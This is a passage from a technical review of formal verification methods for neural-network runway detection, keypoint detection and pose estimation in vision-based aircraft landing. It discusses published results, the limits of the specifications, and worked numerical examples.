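These proofs also make sense only if the true box stays fixed. The blog post *VerifIoU*, which shares its name with the 2025 conference paper on the method, notes that a fixed box suits brightness changes but not geometric ones. If the aircraft's nose drops by one degree, the runway moves by about 4 pixels in a 256-pixel image spanning 60 degrees. A correct detector must move its box by the same amount, but one that kept its box still would pass the fixed-box test and miss a distant runway completely. For turns and shifts, the specification must give the true box's position in each altered image.

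### The box that wins

The network in Cohen and colleagues' experiment outputs one box. Practical detectors such as YOLO output hundreds or thousands of candidates, each with a confidence score, and a procedure called non-maximum suppression decides which ones to report. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, set out its rules:

- Every reported box has at least a minimum confidence.
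- Two reported boxes of the same class never overlap by more than a set IoU.
- If the procedure drops a box that had enough confidence, it must have kept another box of the same class that overlaps it heavily and is at least as confident.

This selection can make a detector fail even when its individual boxes hardly move. Suppose the runway is 10 units wide and two candidate boxes have the correct height and left edge. One is 8 units wide, with an IoU of 0.8 with the runway and a confidence of 0.80. The other is 4.5 units wide, with an IoU of 0.45 and a confidence of 0.78. The two boxes have an IoU of 0.56 with each other, so at a suppression limit of 0.5 the detector keeps only the more confident one, which is the 8-unit box.

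If a slight change in the image alters the confidences to 0.79 and 0.80, the detector reports the bad box and discards the good one. The IoU drops from 0.8 to 0.45. Neither candidate's edges have moved, so a proof that they stay in place would not have ruled out this drop.

### From toy networks to real detectors

Several groups have since tried to verify more of the detector. Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, attach the IoU calculation to the network as extra layers. A general-purpose verifier can then process both together, but the added layers bring back the maxima, minima and divisions that make the naive bounds loose.

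In *IoUCert*, Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026) verify two established types of detector, SSD and YOLO. Both start from preset rectangles, called anchors, spread over the image. For each anchor, the network outputs a confidence score and four adjustments, two for the position of the box's centre and two for its width and height. Exponentials or similar functions convert the adjustments into a box.

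Converting the adjustments into four separate edge intervals would lose information, because the left and right edges both depend on the same centre and width. In the worked example, suppose the verifier has proved that the centre lies between 4.5 and 5.5 horizontally and between 1.75 and 2.25 vertically, with a width of 9 to 11 and a height of 3.5 to 4.5. Calculating the edges from these limits gives the intervals used earlier, with the left edge in [−1, 1], the right in [9, 11], and so on. The smallest box within those intervals is 8 by 3, but the network can't produce it because the width is never below 9. The smallest box it can produce is 9 by 3.5, so the true minimum IoU is 31.5/40 = 0.79, rather than the 0.60 calculated from the edge intervals.

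Brückner and colleagues therefore search over centres and sizes directly. They prove that the worst box is always among 169 combinations of critical points, even though its edges no longer have to lie at the ends of four intervals. A computer can check these combinations quickly.

The tool checks every candidate box that could have the highest confidence. If one box's confidence lies in [0.5, 0.9] and another's in [0.7, 0.8], either could be highest, so both must meet the IoU threshold. A third box in [0.2, 0.6] can be ignored because the second box's confidence is always higher. If the bounds are too loose to decide the result, the tool splits the problem and tries again until it finds a proof or a counterexample for the image, or times out.

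They trained one SSD and two small YOLOv3 detectors on LARD, with 8.7 to 11.3 million weights each, and tested 50 images that each detector handled correctly. The table shows how many of the 50 they proved robust.

| Detector and image size | Brightness 0.1 | Brightness 0.3 | Brightness 0.5 | Contrast 0.1 | Contrast 0.3 | Contrast 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, 128 × 128 | 40 | 9 | 0 | 42 | 30 | 14 |
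| YOLOv3, 64 × 64 | 50 | 50 | 47 | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| YOLOv3, 128 × 128 | 50 | 42 | 40 | 50 | 43 | 40 |

Almost all the other images have a counterexample. Verification timed out on three, all for SSD at brightness 0.5. In one counterexample for a YOLOv3 runway detector, the IoU falls from 0.89 to 0.11.

These brightness changes are far larger than the 0.008 at which Cohen and colleagues' certificates were becoming rare, and the networks are much bigger. This progress weakens the complaint that verification works only on changes too small to see. The networks and training also differ, so the verifier does not account for all of the gain. The tighter IoU bounds barely changed the running time. For SSD at brightness 0.05, the tool needed 1,192 subproblems with the new bounds and 1,236 with Cohen and colleagues' method, but it was slightly slower (405 seconds per image against 390) because each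 bound took longer to compute.

The reported results cover brightness, contrast and motion blur, but not pixel noise. Each of the three varies a single number, while pixel noise varies 49,152 pixel values.

Some of the larger settings also have no physical counterpart. The bigger YOLOv3 model has proofs for 12 images at brightness 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a real camera would record a completely white picture at that setting. At contrast 1.0, no detector has a proof for any image, probably because the altered images covered by that setting include a completely black one.

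The more accurate YOLOv3 model was less robust, so comparing the two models on robustness alone would favor the less accurate one. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the 128-pixel model had an average precision of 0.99 and the 64-pixel model only 0.87, even though the team cropped the smaller images so that the runway was at least 10 pixels in size.

Brückner and colleagues assume that each image contains one object and that the detector reports only its most confident box. They argue that this loses no generality, since keeping the top box is at least as accurate as any other selection rule. But a proof about the simplified detector need not hold for the original, because the simplified detector can be correct where the original is not. This happens, for example, when non-maximum suppression would report a nearby taxiway as well as the runway. The single-object assumption also excludes the parallel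 runways in LARD 2.0.

The detectors are also old designs. Newer versions of YOLO use components, such as attention layers, that are still very hard to verify. The method cannot yet verify the YOLOv8 and YOLOv11 detectors that produced the scores on LARD 2.0.

### Settling for most of the perturbation set

Liu and colleagues verify full-size YOLO networks, including non-maximum suppression, but their guarantee is probabilistic. They estimate that even basic bound propagation through a YOLO network with 640 by 640 colour images could need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory, so they instead run the network on randomly altered copies of the image and use the outputs to estimate a range for every candidate's position and confidence. An exact solver then checks whether non-maximum suppression would report an acceptable box for every combination of values within those ranges.

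The result is a statement of the form "with confidence 1 − β, at least a fraction 1 − α of the altered images still lead to a correct detection". The number of samples for the range estimate is at least

2 ln(1/β)/α + 2 + 2 ln(2/α)/α,

which is about 2,000 for α = β = 0.01. It does not depend on the size of the network, and this is why the method scales.

But random noise is much milder than worst-case noise. In the earlier example of a neuron with 2,700 weights, worst-case noise of 10 grey levels shifts the sum by 270, while random noise spread evenly over the same range typically shifts it by about 3. A guarantee for 99 per cent of random changes is therefore useful evidence about sensor noise, but it is almost no evidence about an attacker or a systematic fault that pushes many pixels in a harmful direction together.

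An older approach keeps the worst-case guarantee but changes the detector. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020) add random noise to many copies of an image, run the detector on each and take the median of each output coordinate. A small change to the original image can only move that median to a nearby percentile, which limits how far the box can shift and therefore how low its IoU can fall. The limit applies only to the modified detector, so an aircraft would have to use it in flight and run the network on many noisy copies of every photograph.

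### Training a detector to be provable

Changing the network before verification can also make the proof easier. Brückner and colleagues changed how their detectors shrink an image between layers. The standard method keeps the largest value in each small block, which a verifier has to approximate. They used the average instead, which a verifier can represent exactly because it is linear.

On 64-pixel images, this reduced YOLOv3's average precision (averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95) only from 0.417 to 0.409. At brightness 0.3, the tool proved the averaging network robust on all 50 images, taking about a minute for each. It proved the standard network robust on 15 images, found counterexamples on two and timed out on 33, taking an average of 27 minutes per image. The comparison covers only the smaller and less accurate of the two YOLOv3 models.

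Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on each training image. Certified training also computes guaranteed bounds on the output over the image's perturbation set, and adds a penalty when those bounds break the property. For a runway box, the penalty could be the amount by which the guaranteed IoU falls short of 0.5. The software would find the worst of the 16 corner boxes and adjust the weights to move its edges towards those of the true box. If the worst box misses the runway altogether, its IoU stays at zero after a small adjustment, so early in training the penalty would also need some other measure of distance.

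Cohen and colleagues argue that their IoU calculation is fast enough to repeat for every training image, but they left certified training of detectors to future work. ANITI (2024), an AI institute in Toulouse that supported their research, presented early results from certified training on surrogate networks, which imitate a slower calculation and are not object detectors. Small input changes fooled these networks 5 to 10 per cent less often, a reduction that would still leave most of the failures in place.

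Training for a guarantee also requires choosing the distance at which the detector should be stable and the IoU it should maintain there, a choice that was not needed for the experiments. A network trained to keep the IoU above 0.5 at six kilometres may lose accuracy at 500 metres, where the position of the box matters more. Cohen and colleagues leave both the distance and the IoU open.

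## Verifying the runway corners and the aircraft's position

Even a perfect bounding box around the runway gives only a rough estimate of the aircraft's position. To calculate the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation), the landing software needs the exact image positions of points with known real-world positions, usually the four runway corners.

### From four corners to a pose

In this example, an aircraft with the LARD 2.0 camera, which has a focal length f of 887 pixels, approaches a runway of width W = 45 metres and length L = 3,000 metres. The aircraft is lined up with the runway, with its wings level, 3,000 metres before the threshold and 173 metres up. In the image, the near end of the runway is 13.3 pixels wide, the far end is 6.7 pixels wide, and the two ends are 25.6 pixels apart vertically.

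The software can work backwards from these measurements. The width w of the near end gives the distance,

Z = f · W / w = 887 × 45 / 13.3 ≈ 3,000 m,

and the gap g between the two ends then gives the height,

h = g · Z(Z + L) / (f · L) ≈ 173 m.

Turning the aircraft's nose moves both ends of the runway across the image by about the same number of pixels. Flying to one side of the centreline moves the near end twice as far as the far end, because the far end is twice as distant. The software can therefore distinguish a turn from a sideways offset.

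In practice, a solver finds all six numbers of the pose together, a task known as Perspective-n-Point (PnP). It guesses a pose, calculates where the known points would appear in the image, compares them with the points the network found, and adjusts the guess. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, write this as choosing the position p and rotation R that minimise

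Σ ‖yᵢ − project(ξᵢ; p, R)‖²,

where yᵢ is the detected image position of point i and ξᵢ is its real position. Four corners supply eight numbers for six unknowns, and the surplus makes consistency checks possible in flight.

The next table shows what happens if the software judges distance from the near end alone and measures its width wrongly by one pixel.

| True distance | True width | Estimate if one pixel too wide | Estimate if one pixel too narrow |
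|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 6.7 pixels | 5,220 m | 7,060 m |
| 3,000 m | 13.3 pixels | 2,790 m | 3,240 m |
| 1,000 m | 39.9 pixels | 976 m | 1,026 m |
| 280 m | 142.6 pixels | 278 m | 282 m |

The error is roughly Z²/(f · W), so doubling the distance quadruples the error. At 3,000 metres, measuring the near end one pixel too wide also lowers the height estimate from 173 to 155 metres. The glide-slope angle falls only from 3.0 to 2.9 degrees, because the errors in distance and height largely cancel.

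A solver that uses all the corners can do somewhat better than this, but Valentin and colleagues warn that the problem becomes sensitive to small errors at low altitudes. At those altitudes, the camera sees the runway almost edge-on, and the gap g shrinks to a few pixels.

### Venus and two earlier Boeing systems

Boeing and Imperial College London had worked together on verification before they turned to runway points. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues (2021) applied Imperial's verifier, Venus, to two Boeing networks, neither of which estimates a pose.

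Venus turns a verification problem into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a list of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU neuron has input z between l and u, with l < 0 < u, and output y. Venus adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and conditions of the form

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

These constraints force y = z if a is 1 and y = 0 if a is 0. Venus also adds the negation of the property, so any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds.

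One of the Boeing networks classifies obstacles from colour images of 255 by 255 pixels. Boeing trained it on vehicles and people, and it should report anything else, such as an aeroplane, as a novel object. Venus had two hours per image to check whether the network was locally robust to noise around 20 correctly classified images. At a noise level of 0.0001, it proved robustness for all 20. At 0.001, it proved robustness for six, found two counterexamples and ran out of time on 12. At 0.01, it proved robustness for none and found ten counterexamples, including an image of a vehicle that the network classified as a novel object.

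The other network helps an aircraft decide whether to abandon a landing at an airport without a control tower. Its eight inputs are the position (two coordinates), heading and speed of the aircraft and of another vehicle. It outputs a probability of collision, and the aircraft abandons the landing if this exceeds 0.75. Kouvaros, Kyono and their colleagues checked that the decision stays the same when the inputs change by up to 1.5. They do not give units, so it is hard to tell how large this change is. Venus proved this for all 50 safe situations and for 45 of the 50 that ended in a collision, in less than a second each.

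The network may be correct in some of the five counterexamples. When the team changed one input at a time, the network was most sensitive to the other vehicle's speed. The team suggests that a slower vehicle may avoid the collision, in which case the specification wrongly forbids a correct change in the network's answer.

### Sixteen points on the runway

In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023) then studied a Boeing prototype that estimates an aircraft's pose during landing. It detects 16 points: the four runway corners, four points on the threshold marking and eight on the touchdown markings. The software shrinks a photograph from 4,000 by 3,096 pixels to 112 by 112 grey-scale pixels and passes it to a U-Net, a network that condenses an image and then expands it. The U-Net outputs 16 heatmaps, one per point,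 and the software takes the highest-scoring pixel in each as that point's position. A standard PnP solver then computes the aircraft's pose from these positions.

The U-Net had 75 layers, about two million weights and 1.6 million non-linear elements, making it much larger than earlier networks of its kind that researchers had verified. It also had connections that skip layers, which Venus could not handle. The team rebuilt Venus to accept these connections and to compute quick, loose bounds first. These bounds determine the sign of many neurons, so Venus applies the slower, tighter methods to fewer neurons.

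The specification requires every one of the 16 points to stay in exactly the same pixel as on the unaltered image:

keyᵢ(f(x)) = keyᵢ(f(x₀)) for i = 1, …, 16 and every x in the perturbation set.

The team ran this on 20 images with a limit of three hours. The grey-level column is calculated on the assumption that pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the contrast sizes are changes from a factor of 1.

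| Change | Size | In grey levels | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.00005 | 0.013 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.0005 | 0.13 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.05 | 13 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.0005 | up to 0.13 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.005 | up to 1.3 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.05 | up to 13 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Noise | 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
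| Noise | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 10⁻³ | 0.26 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

The brightness and contrast results at 0.05 are useful because a camera can easily record a change of that size, about 13 grey levels. The noise proofs have almost no practical value because they cover changes of only 10⁻⁸, about 400,000 times smaller than one grey level. Computers usually store a network's numbers in single precision, where adding 10⁻⁸ to a pixel value above 0.25 does not change the stored number. The table shows only that the true limit for noise lies between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻³, a range of five orders of magnitude.

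Restricting the noise to the area near the points gave a more realistic result. At a noise level of 0.01, or 2.5 grey levels, the U-Net was robust on all the images when only a square of size 2 around each point could change, but on none when the squares were of size 64.

The "same pixel" specification is both too strict and too weak. An image fails if one of its 16 points moves by one pixel, even if the other 15 would keep the pose almost unchanged. But a network that consistently places a corner on a taxiway passes. The pixels are also coarse. If the camera's view spans 60 degrees (the paper does not give the angle), a runway 45 metres wide is about 4 pixels across at one kilometre, and a half-pixel error in that width changes the distance estimate by more than 100 metres.

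Kouvaros and colleagues found that many counterexamples look the same to a person as the original image. They expect the resulting errors to carry over into the pose estimate, but did not calculate how much the estimate would change. Their research group listed specifications for the whole system as future work in SAIL's *Paper on verification of key point detection accepted at KR2023* (2023).

### Limits for each point, or for all of them together

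In *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024) at Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing start from the largest acceptable error in the pose and calculate how far each point may move. They estimate how much moving each point changes the pose, then divide the permitted error among the points so that a verifier can check each one separately. Their example is a parked aeroplane with 23 marked points, photographed from above, but the geometry is the same as for a runway.

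Limiting each corner's error separately doesn't suit the geometry, because the distance estimate depends on the width between the corners. Suppose the aircraft is six kilometres from the runway and the width of the near end may be wrong by at most one pixel. If both near corners shift one pixel to the right, the width and the distance estimate stay the same. If each corner moves one pixel outwards, the width grows by two pixels and the estimate drops to about 4,600 metres.

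A limit of half a pixel per corner protects the width, but it rejects the harmless shift. A limit of one pixel per corner accepts the harmless shift, but also the outward movement that puts the aircraft 1,400 metres too close. The useful condition concerns both errors at once:

−1 ≤ e_right − e_left ≤ 1,

where e_left and e_right are the horizontal errors of the two corners.

In *From Decoupled to Coupled* (March 2026), Luo and Liu verify conditions of this kind directly. Their specification is a list of linear inequalities on the errors of all the points. Their small example, with two points in a 3-by-3 image, has 81 possible combinations of errors. The joint condition allows 30 of them, and the separate limits derived from it allow three.

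The method has three steps:

1. An existing verifier computes a set that contains every group of heatmaps the network could produce on the perturbation set. The set has the form C + α₁G₁ + … + αₘGₘ, where C is a central group of heatmaps, each Gₖ is a pattern of changes, and each αₖ lies between −1 and 1.
2. A MILP looks for heatmaps in that set, and a position for each point, that together break at least one of the inequalities. Each position must score at least as high as every position that the specification allows for that point.
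3. If there is no solution, the points always stay within the joint limits. If there is one, the answer is "unknown", because the set also contains heatmaps that the network can't produce.

For 23 points and heatmaps of 64 by 64 pixels, the MILP starts with about 94,000 yes-or-no variables, most of which are unnecessary. If one pixel's score lies between −2 and 2 and another's between −5.1 and −4.9, the second can never be the highest, so the software drops its variable. When the altered part of the image does not touch the aeroplane, an average of about 50 variables remain.

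### How much the joint method proves

The perturbation sets in these two studies consist of blended images. Luo and Liu paste a person or a vehicle into a photograph and cover every weighted average of the original and the altered copies. Blends that vary only in brightness look like ordinary pictures at intermediate light levels, except where pixel values are clipped at the ends of the scale. Blends with a pasted vehicle show it as semi-transparent in the same place, so a proof does not cover the vehicle one metre further along.

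At full tolerance, the pose may be wrong by up to 10 degrees in each rotation, 4 metres in two directions and 20 metres in the third. The other rows scale these limits down. The table gives the percentage of images with a proof, first for one altered copy with an object in the background, then for four altered copies with objects overlapping the aeroplane.

| Tolerance | Background, joint | Background, separate | Overlapping, joint | Overlapping, separate |
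|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.5% | 47.5% | 51.6% | 31.0% |
| One half | 99.0% | 0% | 46.8% | 0% |
| One fifth | 71.6% | 0% | 20.9% | 0% |
| One tenth | 10.3% | 0% | 1.9% | 0% |

The large advantage over separate limits comes from the specification, since the network and images are the same. Brightness changes of one or two grey levels gave similar results to a background object. At full tolerance, verification took longer than with separate limits, at 12 seconds per image against 8 in the background test and 231 against 66 in the overlapping one.

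The percentages count only images on which the network was accurate enough before any change. At one tenth of the tolerance, the network met the limits on 97 of the 200 original images, and the joint method proved 10 of those in the background test. Random testing with 100 blends found no failure on 86 of the 97. Luo and Liu attribute the gap between 10 and 86 to loose bounds on the heatmaps, although part of it could also come from real counterexamples that the random blends missed.

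Their proof of soundness covers the positions of the points, but a linear approximation relates those positions to the pose, and it can underestimate the pose error. At six kilometres, the formula Z²/(f · W) gives an error of about 900 metres for one pixel. If the runway appears one pixel too narrow, the actual error is 1,060 metres. With a tolerance of 1,000 metres, a system that makes this error would pass the approximate test but violate the requirement.

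### Joining the box proof to the corner proof

Cohen and colleagues propose a "naive combination" of their IoU certificates and the 2023 results for Boeing's U-Net. It takes the smaller of the two tolerated changes. At full certification, their detector tolerated noise of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and the U-Net tolerated 10⁻⁸, so they give 10⁻⁸ for the two stages together. For brightness, the detector tolerated 0.002 and the U-Net 0.00005, so the combined value is 0.00005.

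Taking the minimum would be valid if both networks received fixed views of the same photograph. Every image with noise of up to 10⁻⁸ belongs to both perturbation sets, so both properties would hold. Cropping and resizing would not change this if the crop stayed in place, because each resized pixel is normally a weighted average of original pixels, and averaging does not increase the maximum noise.

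In a landing system, the first network decides where the crop is, so when its box moves, the second network receives different pixels even if the photograph has hardly changed. Where a white runway marking meets dark asphalt, neighbouring pixels might differ by 200 grey levels. If the crop slides sideways by a thousandth of a pixel and the software interpolates, a pixel on that edge changes by about 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 80,000 times the noise of 10⁻⁸ that the second proof covers. The crop could move by only about a hundred-millionth of a pixel before exceeding that limit, whereas the first proof allows a shift of about 20 pixels for a box 140 pixels wide.

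Moving the crop also changes the position that the second network should report. If a corner is at pixel 150 of the photograph and the crop starts at pixel 100, the correct position is 50. If the crop starts at pixel 103 instead, it is 47. A network that still reports 50 satisfies the "same pixel" specification, but the software converts its answer back to pixel 153. Resizing the crop causes a related error. If the box becomes 10 per cent wider and the reported positions inside the resized crop stay the same, the runway seems 10 per cent wider and the calculated distance is 9 per cent too short.

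An IoU of 0.5 allows a box that misses the near half of the runway, so the crop may cut off the two near corners unless the software adds a generous margin. Because Boeing's method takes the highest-scoring pixel in every heatmap, it would still report a position for each missing corner, and the PnP solver would use it.

If each stage has proofs for 90 per cent of the same images, between 80 and 90 per cent of those images have proofs for both stages, so the smaller percentage is only an upper limit on the combined share. The percentages here cannot be combined even in this way, because they come from different images. Cohen and colleagues used simulated approaches to one airport, while Boeing's U-Net processed whole photographs and was never the second stage of Cohen and colleagues' detector.

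An end-to-end proof would have to pass each stage's result to the next. The first-stage verifier already computes an interval for each edge of the box. The second-stage proof would need to cover every crop within those intervals, together with every permitted pixel change, and compare the reported corners with their true positions in the full photograph. If the software rounds the crop to whole pixels and each edge can move by two pixels either way, one image has 5⁴ = 625 crops to verify. If each edge can move by 20 pixels either way, it has about 2.8 million. The last stage would need guaranteed limits on the pose for every allowed combination of corner errors, instead of the linear approximation.

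## Replacing pixel noise with a model of the camera

Even a proof that linked the box, corners and pose would cover only slight changes to one photograph, taken from one point in the approach cone. If an aircraft with the LARD 2.0 camera moves one metre sideways at a distance of 3,000 metres, the near end of the runway shifts by about 0.3 pixels in the image, and pixels along the edges of its white paint change by about 60 grey levels. Cohen and colleagues' noise proofs for runway boxes covered changes of only about 0.2 grey levels.

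Raising the noise level to 60 would not help. The perturbation set would then include the sideways move, but also countless images that no position can produce, and the network would fail on some of them. To cover only the images that matter, the verifier needs a function, camera(s), that gives the image recorded in state s, here the aircraft's pose. The specification for a network N that estimates the state then becomes

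‖N(camera(s)) − s‖ ≤ tolerance, for every s in a region S.

The inputs are now a few numbers with a physical meaning, and the right answer is known for each input. If the network steers the aircraft, a closed-loop proof can cover the full cycle from state to image to command to next state, and show that the aircraft never reaches an unsafe state. Some researchers derive the camera function from geometry, and others train a network to imitate the camera.

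### Drawing the runway with ReLUs

NNLander-VeriF, the 2022 framework by Santa Cruz and Shoukry, models the runway as the two lines along its sides and the camera as an ideal pinhole that records 16 by 16 black-or-white pixels. Modelling a pinhole camera requires dividing by distance, which a ReLU network cannot do exactly. The researchers avoid the division by describing the aircraft's state by where the ends of a runway line fall in the image, instead of in metres and degrees. For a known runway and camera, they can convert either description into the other.

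The remaining task is to decide which pixels the line passes through, and ReLU neurons can do this:

1. For each edge of a pixel, simple formulas show on which side of it the two ends of the runway line lie, and on which side of the runway line the two ends of the edge lie.
2. The runway line crosses the edge if both pairs lie on opposite sides, which means that the numbers in each pair have opposite signs.
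3. Two numbers have the same sign when |a + b| = |a| + |b|, and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so ReLU neurons can compare the signs.
4. If the line crosses any of the four edges, the pixel turns white.

This takes 68 neurons per pixel for each line, or about 35,000 for the whole image. The pixels' positions determine the neurons' weights, so they need no training. The researchers attach these neurons to the controller, a small network that sets how fast the nose pitches up or down. An ordinary verifier can then treat the result as one network.

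To follow the aircraft over time, they divide the states into 16³ = 4,096 cells. For the centre of each cell, they calculate which cell the aircraft enters next. Other states in the same cell may lead to different commands, so they let the command differ from its value at the centre by up to μ, and include every cell the aircraft could then reach. They increase μ until the safety property fails. A verifier then has to prove that the real difference within each cell stays below the largest safe μ.

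Building and checking the map of cells took 2,000 to 7,000 seconds for each value of μ. The verifier averaged 76 seconds per cell, so all 4,096 cells would take about three and a half days. The published timings cover 100 random cells and the first 500. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the controller satisfied the specification.

The property requires only that the aircraft avoid one unsafe region, at a distance of 800 metres, a height of 200 metres and a pitch of 57 degrees. It does not require a landing on the runway. The check covers the next 20 steps, which is two seconds or 50 metres of flight. The largest safe μ was 1.1 radians per second, so commands within one cell may differ from the central one by 63 degrees per second, far more than an airliner pitches on a normal approach. The sample landing starts 1,000 metres up and 1,000 metres out, which requires a descent of about 45 degrees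 instead of the usual 3.

### Bounding every image from a region

Real images contain more than two lines. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) uses the same drawn runway to build a filter for cluttered scenes. The method divides the possible states into regions and calculates, for each one, which pixels the runway could turn white. The filter blacks out all other pixels. It then checks whether the remaining pixels form a line that the runway could produce from that region. If they do, the aircraft must be in that region. An unverified network then estimates the state from the filtered image, and the software replaces any estimate outside the region with the region's centre.

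The method finds the possible pixel values using a property called mixed monotonicity. If a pixel's value only rises as the aircraft climbs, its limits over a range of heights are its values at the two ends. If the value can also fall, the method needs a limit on how steeply it falls. Suppose the value is 0.1 at the lowest height and 0.6 at the highest, and a fall could subtract at most 0.2 over the whole range. The value then stays between 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 and 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The method makes this correction for each input. A pixel with an upper limit of 0 is black in every image from the region.

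The researchers tested the filter with an event camera, which records changes in brightness, and a model runway 0.3 metres long and 0.2 metres wide. The camera was 0.8 to 1 metre high and 1.6 to 1.8 metres away, so it looked down at the runway at nearly 30 degrees. Its pitch varied by 0.2 radians and its sideways position was fixed. Preparing the filters took about 20 minutes for each of 27 regions, or about nine hours in total.

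The certified error is at most 4·L·δ, where δ is the size of a region and L limits how far the state can change when the ends of the runway move in the image. The paper does not calculate this bound for the test, but it reports errors of 0.0777 and 0.045 for two images and states that both are within the bound.

The guarantee assumes that nothing else in the scene looks like a runway and that no other object affects the pixels close to the runway. A parallel runway, like the one at Vero Beach, violates the first assumption, and a taxiway that joins the runway could violate the second.

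### A certified error and what it is worth

In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) draw painted shapes instead of bare lines and let all six numbers of the pose vary. A pixel turns white if it lies on the same side of every edge of a projected polygon. The runway markings need 19 polygons, and a slow-vehicle road sign needs two. This drawing program, the geometric generative model, can produce any number of images with known poses, which the team uses to train an ordinary network to recover the pose from the image.

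They then test the network on a grid of poses and limit how much worse it can be between grid points. If the target is the only object in view, the bound is

error ≤ (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε.

Here ε is the largest error on the grid and η is the grid spacing. L₁ limits how fast the image changes as the camera moves, L₂ limits how fast the estimate changes with the image, and δ is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image. Any pose is within η of a grid pose, where the error is at most ε. Moving from that grid pose to the actual pose changes the pose by up to η and the estimate by up to L₁L₂ times that distance. The δ term accounts for poses that look identical.

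The grid spacing was 50 millimetres and 5 degrees. The team set L₁ to 1, and δ to 0 because no two grid poses produced the same image. For the runway markings, this gives 50 × (0.398 + 1) + 1,963 = 2,033 millimetres. The last column of the table, calculated from the ranges of the poses, shows the largest possible error for a program that ignores the image and always answers with the middle of the range.

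| Target | Distance range | Grid poses | Largest grid error | Certified error | Always answering "the middle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-vehicle sign | 0.35–1.5 m | 1.6 million | 375 mm, 16.0° | 434 mm, 21.8° | 816 mm, 45° |
| Runway markings, 0.3 × 0.1 m | 1.2–4 m | 5.8 million | 1,963 mm, 24.5° | 2,033 mm, 31.5° | 1,637 mm, 20° |

The certificate for the sign carries some information, but the one for the runway is worse than a constant guess. The network's error is usually much smaller than the certified bound, with a median of 128 millimetres on 10,000 random runway poses. The most accurate classical solver had a median error of 23 millimetres, but it gave no usable answer for 11 per cent of the poses, whereas the network always gave one.

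The constants in the bound are also doubtful. For the sign, L₁L₂ is 0.165, so moving the camera by a metre could change the estimate by at most 165 millimetres. The true position would change by 1,000 millimetres, so the error at one of the two positions would have to be at least (1,000 − 165)/2, or about 417 millimetres. But the grid includes positions a metre apart, and its largest error was 375 millimetres. At least one of these figures must be wrong, most likely L₁ = 1. A black-and-white camera has no such constant, because a pixel flips the moment an edge crosses it, however small the movement. The argument could work with a limit on how much the image changes over one grid step, but the team would have to prove that limit, and the certified errors would probably rise.

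Drawing one runway image of 640 by 480 pixels takes about 31 milliseconds, so drawing the whole grid would take about 50 hours for the runway and an hour and a half for the sign. The trained network can process all 27 regions of a cluttered scene in about 4 milliseconds, which is fast enough for live use.

### A network that imitates the camera

The learned route does not require a written description of the scene's shape. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, apply it to a network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline of a runway. They train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a second network learns to distinguish them from the training images. The generator improves until the two sets of images are hard to tell apart.

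Two of the generator's four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. The other two can take any value from −1 to 1 and represent everything else that affects the picture, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. The 10,000 training images come from the X-Plane simulator and show a 200-metre stretch of one runway.

The team joins the generator to the steering network, so the combined network that the verifier analyses has four inputs instead of 128 pixels. They divide the aircraft's states into cells, and the verifier bounds the steering angle over each cell. For example, an aircraft 5 metres from the centreline and parallel to it should steer by −0.74 × 5 = −3.7 degrees. Suppose the verifier can only narrow the angle to between −5 and −2 degrees. At the taxiing speed of 5 metres a second, the heading then changes by between −5 and −2 degrees over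 the next second, and the analysis counts every cell in that range as reachable.

The analysis then works backwards. It marks every cell off the runway as unsafe, then every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one, and repeats this until it finds no more. Any cell left unmarked is safe. Katz and colleagues used this method to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. They used a similar forward analysis to prove that it moves close to the centre within a few seconds. Both results hold for every image that the generator can produce.

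These proofs required heavy simplification. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that the earlier work reduced the original colour images from 200 by 360 pixels to 8 by 16 in grey. This cut each image from 216,000 numbers to 128. The first generator was also too complex for the verifier, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller network to copy it. The proof therefore applies to the smaller network, which approximates a generator that itself imitates a simulator. The 2024 work reduces the error that builds up at each time step by treating the generator, the controller and the equations of motion as one network.

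The generator's two free numbers also have no physical meaning, so nobody knows how far they vary, and wide limits let in images that the camera would never record. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove these numbers, so each state produces exactly one image. They also train the model to reproduce the controller's response rather than every pixel. To find which pixels matter, they cover small patches of the image and measure how much the controller's command changes.

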